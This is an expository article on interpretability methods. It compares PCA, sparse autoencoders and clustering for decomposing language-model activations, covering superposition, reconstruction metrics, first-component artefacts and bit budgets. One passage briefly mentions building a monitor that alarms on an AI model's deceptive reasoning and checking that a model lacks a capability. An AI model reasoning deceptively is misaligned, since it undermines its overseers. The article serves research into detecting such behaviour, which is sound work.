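# Coverage and legibility in decompositions of neural network activations: PCA, sparse dictionaries and the alternatives

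## What is a decomposition of activations, and why do coverage and legibility pull apart?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that later layers use. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an *activation*. The individual numbers are seldom interpretable, so researchers who want to know what a network has computed often start by rewriting the activation as a weighted sum of a fixed set of directions, which is called a *decomposition*. A *component* is one of these directions together with its weight, or *coefficient*, on each input.

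There are infinitely many ways to decompose the same activations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, gives perpendicular directions. Nearly all of them have a non-zero coefficient on every input, so the decomposition is *dense*. A *sparse dictionary* usually has more directions than the activation has numbers, but only a few have a non-zero coefficient on any one input. Researchers commonly learn such a dictionary with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained for the purpose. PCA can account for all of an activation, but people often cannot tell what its components stand for. An SAE's components are easier to name, but together they miss part of the activation. This difference comes partly from the methods themselves and partly from how networks seem to store information.

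### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and the activation that researchers often decompose is the transformer's *residual stream*. The model first looks up a vector for the token, its embedding. Every layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text; multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the $k$-th attention layer and the $k$-th MLP, then after $\ell$ such pairs the residual stream is

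$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts from this sum to reverse-engineer small transformers. Apart from a rescaling step, every layer takes its input from the residual stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. Rotating the whole space, and the layers' matrices to match, would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So the stream's coordinate axes have no special status, and the analyst has to find any meaningful directions. The coordinates inside an MLP, called its *neurons*, do have special status because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

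The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and about as many neurons in later layers will read from it. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors expected activation vectors in this kind of bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

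A decomposition of an activation $x$ has the general form

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions, $z_i(x)$ is the coefficient of component $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use this formula for sparse autoencoders, and PCA fits it equally well. The formula is only as good as the assumption behind it, that networks store information along directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat that assumption as a useful approximation in some settings. They list counterexamples too, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

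### How PCA chooses its directions

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces PCA with the example of a ball on a spring, moving back and forth along a line. Three cameras at arbitrary angles each record two coordinates, so every frame has six numbers, although one would be enough to describe the motion. The aim of PCA is to recover the single axis along which the ball moves.

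The recipe starts from the covariance matrix. Take $N$ activations, subtract their mean $\mu$, and average the products of every pair of coordinates:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_j-\mu)(x_j-\mu)^T.$$

The variance of the data along a unit direction $v$ is then $v^T C v$. PCA takes as $v_1$ the direction with the greatest variance, as $v_2$ the direction with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on until there are as many directions as the activation has dimensions. (They are the eigenvectors of $C$.) The coefficient of a component is the projection $z_i = v_i^T(x-\mu)$, and the first $k$ components give the reconstruction

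$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i v_i.$$

With all the components the reconstruction is exact. With fewer, the average squared error equals the variance along the directions left out.

*Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis, 2015) states that the top $k$ principal directions give the smallest squared error of any pair of linear maps that compresses the data into $k$ numbers and expands it again. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total variance is the sum of the variance a projection keeps and the variance it loses, so the projection that keeps the most variance also has the smallest squared error.

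PCA assumes that the directions of large variance are the interesting ones, as Shlens acknowledges. Nothing in the method favours components that each stand for one thing.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its directions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The classic kind compresses, with a middle layer narrower than the input, and if both halves are linear then PCA is the best solution, as *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, points out. In a sparse autoencoder the middle layer is usually wider than the input, and a constraint keeps most of it at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline form as

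$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, computes the coefficients; ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, on the right, adds up the directions, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. A component of a sparse autoencoder goes by the name *latent*, which leaves the word *feature* free for a property that the model itself represents. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

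$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

Ideally, developers would penalise the number of non-zero coefficients, whose average over inputs is the *L0*. But small changes to the coefficients leave this count the same, so gradient descent can't reduce it, and developers penalise the L1 sum instead. Training could lower the L1 penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate, so developers usually hold the directions at unit length. Even then, the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, including those of latents that should be fully on, which researchers call shrinkage.

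Gao and colleagues avoid it by setting the sparsity directly. Their encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and $k$ fixes the L0 in advance. Dictionaries of either form can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

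Older work uses "sparse" in another sense. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis wanted encoders in which each component depends on only a few of the original variables, and they described a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. Their approach helps when the original variables have meanings of their own, as genes and financial assets do. The coordinates of a residual stream don't have such meanings, so a component that depends on only five of them is no easier to interpret. In a sparse dictionary, "sparse" means that each latent is active on few inputs, though it may involve every coordinate.

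### Coverage, legibility and why safety work needs both

*Coverage* is how much of the activations, or of the computation that uses them, a decomposition accounts for. The usual measure for activations is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a method that always returns the mean. To measure coverage of the computation, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

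*Legibility* is how well a person or a model can say what a single component stands for and predict when it is active. It is harder to measure than coverage. One common method is to score a written description of a component by how well a language model can use it to predict the component's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this method to compare dictionary latents with PCA and other alternatives.

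Bricken and colleagues say a useful decomposition should have both legibility and coverage. People should be able to interpret when each component is active, and its effects on later layers should fit that interpretation. The components should also explain a significant part of what the layer does.

Coverage and legibility serve different needs in safety work. A developer who wants an alarm for deceptive reasoning needs a component whose meaning someone has established, so a complete decomposition into unreadable parts doesn't help. But Barez and colleagues also name a task for which legible parts are not enough: verifying that a model lacks some capability. Behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, which is a reason to examine the model's internals. Yet if a tenth of the variance lies outside the named components, an inspector could interpret every one of them correctly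 and still miss the capability, because a small share of the variance may matter a great deal to what the model does.

Any decomposition involves some tension, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes as a trade-off between the number of objects in use and the quality of the reconstruction. In a sparse autoencoder, increasing $k$, the number of active components, lowers the error. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, which is how many components a full PCA uses. But the number of active components can't be the whole explanation, because an analyst can keep just three principal components and find that all three are mixtures. To explain this, most researchers turn to a hypothesis about the network itself.

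### Superposition

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The *superposition* hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network has more features to store than dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. This is possible because, although a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature also produces a faint signal along every direction that overlaps with its own.

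*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks. Each artificial input has, for example, 20 features, and each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the 20 numbers into 5 and is trained to reconstruct them, either with a linear map alone or with a ReLU at the end. Some features count for more than others in the loss. The linear network always learned the five most important features and dropped the rest, which is essentially what PCA does. The ReLU network did the same when the features were dense, but represented more than five when they were sparse.

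The reason shows in the loss. For the linear network it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The left-hand sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum rises whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network that cost always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU at the output, a negative overlap costs nothing so long as only one feature is active, because the stray signal is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two features can then share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage, Hume and their co-authors found two perpendicular directions when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time there were two such opposed pairs, and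 at 90% all five features fitted, as a pentagon.

If activations in real models have this structure, PCA will inevitably mix features. It gives at most $d$ directions, all perpendicular, but there are more than $d$ features, and their directions are not all perpendicular. Most features therefore cannot be principal components, and a typical principal component will combine many features.

According to the paper itself, it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The best achievable loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7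 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

### Three features in a plane

Triangles are among the shapes that appeared in the trained toy models, and a triangle is enough to show how the two methods come apart. Take three features with unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\quad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

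Exactly one feature is active on each input, at strength 1, and each takes a third of the inputs. The mean is zero, and the covariance is

$$C=\tfrac13\left(f_1f_1^T+f_2f_2^T+f_3f_3^T\right)=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&0\\0&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12 I.$$

Half the identity matrix means that the variance is ½ in every direction. No direction is better than any other, so every perpendicular pair of axes is a valid PCA solution, and which pair comes out is an accident of the software or of sampling noise. One axis alone leaves an FVU of 0.5. Full coverage takes both. Here are the coefficients for two of the valid pairs, next to those of a dictionary that contains the three features themselves:

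| Active feature | PCA, axes at 0° and 90° | PCA, axes at 45° and 135° | Three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $f_2$ | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.97 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $f_3$ | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.97, −0.26 | 0, 0, 1 |

At 0°, the first axis lies along $f_1$, but its coefficient is still −0.5 when that feature is absent, and the other axis is "feature 2 minus feature 3". At 45° and 135°, every feature changes the coefficients on both axes. Two perpendicular axes cannot both line up with features 120° apart. More data would not help, because the covariance matrix is $\tfrac12 I$ both for these three directions and for points spread evenly around a circle.

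A sparse autoencoder produces the dictionary column if its encoder rows and decoder columns are the three features and its offsets are zero. On the input $f_1$, the encoder's products are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $f_1$ exactly. The FVU is 0 and the L0 is 1. With an L1 penalty, the best coefficient $z$ minimises $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, so $z = 1-\lambda/2$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the coefficient shrinks to 0.95, which leaves 0.25% of the variance unexplained. The top-$k$ form with $k=1$ has no such loss.

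All this depends on only one feature being active at a time. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are active together. Their sum is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, the ReLU encoder assigns ½ to each, and the reconstruction has half the correct length. The two PCA axes recover the same vector exactly. PCA keeps its coverage regardless of which features are active together, but this doesn't make its components more legible.

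### Adding a continuous axis

Now suppose every activation also has a part along a direction $e$ perpendicular to the plane. Its size $t$ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, independent of which feature is active. It might represent something every token has to some degree, like the formality of the text. The variance of $t$ is 3 and the plane contributes 1, so the total variance is 4.

PCA's first component is now $e$, and its coefficient is exactly $t$, with the correct sign. This component covers three quarters of the variance, but PCA's description of the plane is as hard to interpret as before.

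The dictionary's coefficients cannot be negative, so it can represent the new axis with two latents, one along $e$ for positive $t$ and one along $-e$ for negative $t$. Together with the triangle, that makes five latents, which give full coverage with two active on almost every input. But the pair represents a single quantity, and one or the other is nearly always on, so it isn't a sparse feature in the usual sense. Shifting the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to the bottom of the range would allow a single latent with coefficient $t+3$ instead. That latent is also on for almost every input, and its average coefficient is 3, compared with 1.5 for the pair, so an L1 penalty is smaller for the pair. If $t$ had no lower limit, no offset would be low enough for a single latent to cover the axis.

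So PCA is better for a quantity that is always present and can take either sign, while a sparse dictionary is better for features when only a few are active at a time. Real activations may well contain both; Gao and colleagues found many latents that were active on a very large share of inputs when they allowed a high $k$.

Making the dictionary sparser does not solve the problem. With $k=1$ and the same five latents, the encoder keeps whichever coefficient is larger, $|t|$ or 1. On two thirds of inputs that is $|t|$, so the reconstruction omits the triangle feature. The FVU rises from 0 to 7/36, or about 0.19. A wider dictionary can lower it again. If we divide the range of $t$ into 20 steps and give every combination of step and feature its own latent, we get 60 latents, one active at a time, and the FVU falls below 0.002. But one latent now stands for "feature 2 with $t$ near 1.35", its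 neighbour for "feature 2 with $t$ near 1.65", and no latent stands for feature 2 or for $t$ on its own. Gao and colleagues describe the limit of this process, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with $k=1$ reconstructs every activation perfectly and has no structure at all.

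## How much of the activations does each method reconstruct on an equal budget?

A full PCA reconstructs every activation exactly, but it uses as many coefficients as the activation has dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, that means 2,304 numbers per token, where a sparse autoencoder might use 64. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. If the budget is the number of non-zero coefficients, sparse autoencoders reconstruct far more than PCA. But they also draw on thousands of directions, and the gap narrows if the budget accounts for this. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct more on the models for which there are enough published figures to make the comparison.

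### Why no fixed set of directions beats PCA

Suppose a method subtracts the mean from each activation, compresses the result into $k$ numbers with one linear map, and expands them with another. All the reconstructions then lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. The closest point in a subspace to a mean-subtracted activation is its perpendicular projection, so the only choice left is which subspace to use.

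Let $u_1,\dots,u_k$ be perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace, and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the principal directions $v_1, v_2,\dots$ of the covariance matrix $C$. The variance that the subspace captures is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i^T C\,u_i=\sum_{j} w_j\lambda_j,\qquad w_j=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2.$$

The weight $w_j$ measures how much of $v_j$ lies inside the subspace. No weight can exceed 1, and the weights add up to $k$. The weighted sum of the variances is therefore largest when the $k$ largest variances each have weight 1, which happens when the subspace contains the first $k$ principal directions. The error is then the variance along the remaining directions, which is zero when $k$ equals the number of dimensions.

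The proof assumes that every input shares the same subspace. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this restriction, because its encoder activates different latents on different inputs. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) describe the encoder as dividing the space of activations into regions, one for each set of active latents. Within a region, the reconstruction is a linear map plus a constant. They prove that the most accurate map for any region is a PCA fitted to the activations in that region alone. If there is only one region, this is the standard result that PCA is optimal.

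With many regions, a separate PCA in each would be more accurate than a sparse autoencoder, which has to build all its regional maps from one shared list of directions. But the third coefficient of a local PCA in one region is unrelated to the third coefficient in the next, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latent can keep the same meaning everywhere because the directions are shared. Budd and colleagues compared the methods on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The sparse autoencoder had a smaller error than replacing each point with its cluster's mean, but a larger error than adding one local principal component per cluster.

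The triangle of three features, with one active at a time, shows that a sparse dictionary benefits separately from selecting directions for each input and from having better directions to select from. With one coefficient per input, a fixed principal component has an FVU of 0.5. If the encoder can instead use whichever of the axes at 0° and 90° has the larger coefficient, it reconstructs $f_1$ exactly and misses a quarter of the squared length of $f_2$ and of $f_3$, so the FVU falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. The FVU reaches zero only if the dictionary contains the three features themselves.

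### PCA and sparse autoencoders at 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this three-way comparison on nine language models. They compared the methods only on the variance outside the first principal component (PC1), which they call *content*, because any method that gets PC1 right will score close to 100% on the total variance. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along PC1. The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values that early MLP layers write into a few coordinates at a few token positions. These tokens act as *attention sinks*, to which later layers direct a lot of attention largely regardless of what the text is about. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have such large activations.

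Their sparse autoencoders are of the top-$k$ kind, with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They trained them on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. "Fixed PCA" uses principal components 2 to 65 on every token. "Adaptive PCA" keeps the 64 components outside PC1 that have the largest coefficients on the token at hand. The content FVUs for seven of the models are:

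| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The sparse autoencoder has the lowest error on all nine models, but it still misses 12% to 32% of the content variance. If anything, the comparison favours PCA, which uses all 64 coefficients for content, while the sparse autoencoder also has to reconstruct PC1 with its 64.

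Selecting components for each token accounts for 23% to 57% of the sparse autoencoder's lead over fixed PCA, depending on the model. The rest comes from the dictionary, but these figures can't separate the effect of learning the directions from the effect of having four times as many.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) does separate them, using AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarise a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel as a vector. It compares PCA, ordinary sparse autoencoders, and a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is 1,024 fixed random directions, so that only the encoder is trained. The first 16 principal components explained 70% of the variance of AlphaEarth's vectors. With 16 active directions per vector, the random dictionary explained 78% and the trained dictionary 97%. For Tessera, the three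 figures were 52%, 54% and about 92%.

So selecting directions from a large random set raised the explained share by eight percentage points on AlphaEarth and two on Tessera, and learning the directions raised it far more. Going from 512 to 2,048 directions changed the share by less than one point. The AlphaEarth and Tessera vectors have only 64 and 128 dimensions, however, and don't come from a language model. Width mattered more in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, where halving the dictionary raised the content FVU from 0.149 to 0.176 and doubling it lowered the FVU to 0.131.

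### How 99.96% explained can leave a third unexplained

Most published scores for sparse autoencoders include PC1, and a little algebra shows what this does to them. The reconstruction error on any input has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

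If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and a dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but has a content FVU of 0.30, the total FVU is $0.01\times 0.30 = 0.003$. The dictionary therefore explains 99.7% of the total variance, even though it misses 30% of the variance outside PC1.

In the sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, the error along PC1 was under 0.3% of the whole error. The total FVU therefore understates the content FVU by a factor of almost exactly $1/(1-w_1)$. On held-out text they measured:

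| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the understatement is about 890-fold. PC1 alone, without a dictionary, would explain 99.89% of the variance, so the 64 latents together appear to add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

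This problem is small in OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 and in the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the content FVU is only 2% to 5% above the total. Preprocessing is part of the reason. OpenAI rescaled each activation before encoding it, and for one of its dictionaries the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 1.03 in the rescaled space and 10.9 in the original one. The size of the problem also depends on the layer and on which tokens are included. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations sit mainly at the first position of each text, and leaving that position out cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still holds 99.7% of the variance after the same step.

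### Why the most important latents differ between training runs

PC1 also interferes with finding important latents. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. They retrained the same sparse autoencoder from a different random start and counted a latent as matched if the new dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

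One would expect the reverse, since the model and its data should pin down the important directions best. The explanation is that a top-$k$ dictionary can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. A single latent along the unit vector $v$ of PC1 can do it. So can two latents that point 80° away from $v$ on opposite sides,

$$d_{\pm}=\cos 80^\circ\, v\pm\sin 80^\circ\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. To rebuild a PC1 signal of size $a$, each needs a coefficient of about $2.9a$, and their sideways parts cancel. The training loss is the same for any choice of $u$, so the choice depends on the random start. If someone now deletes one of the two, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, and the reconstruction acquires an error of about $2.8a$ in a direction that had nothing to do with the input. On a token with a massive activation, $a$ is enormous.

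Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents in each model, about 1% of those in use. They tested the explanation by deleting only the part of each important latent that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage done by deleting the whole latent. Much of the latents' apparent importance is therefore an artefact of how the dictionary combines them to reconstruct PC1.

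A penalty on the size of the coefficients should favour the single aligned latent, because the pair at 80° needs a combined coefficient of $5.8a$ to match what the aligned latent contributes with a coefficient of $a$. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their top-$k$ training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and content FVU changed by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned latents also rose, from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and most of them now recurred. The penalty seems to make runs divide PC1 among latents in a repeatable way, without reducing it to one latent.

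### Handling the first component separately

The more direct remedy, which Delisle and Tan call *bypass*, combines PCA with a sparse dictionary. They subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train a sparse autoencoder on the remainder, and add the PC1 part back to the autoencoder's output. The sparse dictionary then doesn't have to represent the quantity that is always present, because one dense component does.

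In every model where the important latents had been less repeatable than average, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The content FVU fell by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, and by 1% to 5% on the other eight models. Part of the gain comes from freeing latents that had been rebuilding PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary sparse autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active latents for this.

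Bypass with 64 latents has 65 coefficients, so Delisle and Tan also trained versions with 63 latents plus PC1. These kept 99% of the improvement on Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% of it on the three other models they tried. The extra coefficient is therefore not the main reason for the gain. Bypass also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

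If a dictionary already exists, PC1-aligned latents can be left out of the importance ranking without any retraining. With them left out, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 latents recurred. This does not change the reconstruction.

The corrected rankings also pick out more useful latents in some models. In one test, Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0% with the ordinary ranking and 37.5% with bypass. It rose from 0% to 7% on GPT-2, and only to 2% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it was about 64% with either ranking. Written descriptions of the top latents also predicted their activity better after bypass on five of the eight models tested, regardless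 of which of two language models wrote them. The predictions were worse on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### What is an equal budget?

Sixty-four coefficients of a fixed PCA always belong to the same 64 directions. With a sparse autoencoder, one also has to know which latents are active, and that is extra information. Bits make the two comparable. The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 16,384 latents, and specifying which 64 of them are active takes

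$$\log_2\binom{16384}{64}\approx 600 \text{ bits}.$$

At 8 bits per coefficient, the values take another 512 bits, for a total of about 1,112. The same number of bits could encode the coefficients of 139 principal components.

Even with 139 components, PCA would miss more of the content variance than the sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 64 components of the fixed PCA explain 31% of the content variance, or 0.48% each on average. Principal components come in order of decreasing variance, so none of the next 75 can explain more than that average. With 139 components, PCA could therefore explain at most 67% and would miss at least 33%, compared with the sparse autoencoder's 25%. By the same reasoning, PCA would miss at least 45% on Pythia-6.9B, compared with 28% for the sparse autoencoder. This reasoning gives no useful limit for Gemma-2-2B, because the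 first 64 components already explain almost half of the content variance. The sparse autoencoder's lead there could be much smaller on a budget of bits than in the table.

The dictionary also takes up space. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 67 million numbers. Storing them at 8 bits each adds 107 bits per token when spread over the five million training tokens, which is enough for another 13 principal components. Even with those, PCA would still miss at least 27%. With more text, the dictionary's bits per token become negligible.

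Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned this kind of accounting into a criterion for choosing sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending activations to someone in two parts, first the coefficients and then the decoder that turns them back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data the coefficients make up nearly all of the cost. If there are $D$ latents and each coefficient needs $B$ bits, the message for one activation is at most about

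$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits long. The formula gives an upper limit because it pays for the order of the active latents, which doesn't matter. For 64 of 16,384 latents it allows 896 bits for the selection, when 600 are enough.

The paper's example is a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per coefficient, one token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one entry active. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 D$ where the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,000. The sparse autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but the comparison favors it because it is allowed to lose 7% of the variance while the other two lose none.

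The number of bits is lowest at moderate sparsity, whereas minimizing L0 alone always favors a sparser code. Suppose two properties A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. A dictionary with three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has an L0 of 0.19. But an efficient code for which latents are on takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three, so the shorter description keeps A and B separate. If A and B always occurred together, a single latent for "both" would halve the number of bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders for images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest autoencoders learned something close to whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments, some of them like principal components.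 The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents that represented pen strokes.

A budget should also include the error a method leaves. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) count the bits for the selection, the coefficients, the dictionary and the remaining error, up to a tolerance fixed in advance. To set the tolerance, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until it became worse at its tasks. Classification and segmentation hardly got worse as long as 80% of the variance remained, but depth estimation needed about 90%.

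Fel and colleagues used this measure to test dictionaries whose directions come in small blocks that switch on and off together. Specifying which blocks are on takes fewer bits than specifying single directions. If the 16,384 directions formed 4,096 blocks of four, choosing 16 blocks would take about 148 bits, compared with 600 for choosing 64 single directions. On DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity that they tried, and blocks of two to four directions did best. A fixed PCA is the extreme case, with one large block that is always on and takes no bits to specify. Fel and colleagues compared only sparse dictionaries, so their tests don't show how PCA's description length would compare.

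None of these budgets penalizes latents that mix several concepts, and mixing can improve reconstruction. For example, if two concepts with perpendicular directions always occur together and only one latent can be active, a latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs their sum perfectly, while a latent for just one concept misses the other. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best reconstruction for a given number of active latents. In their simplified model, how much reconstruction suffers from limiting mixing depends on how often concepts occur together. So some of the sparse autoencoder's lead at 64 coefficients may come from latents that combine concepts, which would mean it gained that coverage at the expense of legibility.

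### Clustering with a single active component

K-means clustering uses the smallest possible budget, one active component. It replaces each activation with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres, so the only information stored per activation is the cluster's number, which takes 12 bits for 4,096 clusters and 14 for 16,384. *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of research notes on the forum LessWrong, applied k-means to Pythia-70M to test whether the high scores of sparse autoencoders are evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

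In the corrected results, clustering explains 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders and less than better ones. An error had made the clusters appear to match sparse autoencoders with more than a hundred active latents. stefanhex no longer counts the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. The first principal component may account for part of the result, since Delisle and Tan found that it holds about 82% of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-70M, though on different text.

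The mistake came from comparing scores that used two different formulas for FVU. One is the usual ratio of squared error to total variance around the mean $\mu$. The other, which the benchmark suite SAEBench uses, takes the ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios:

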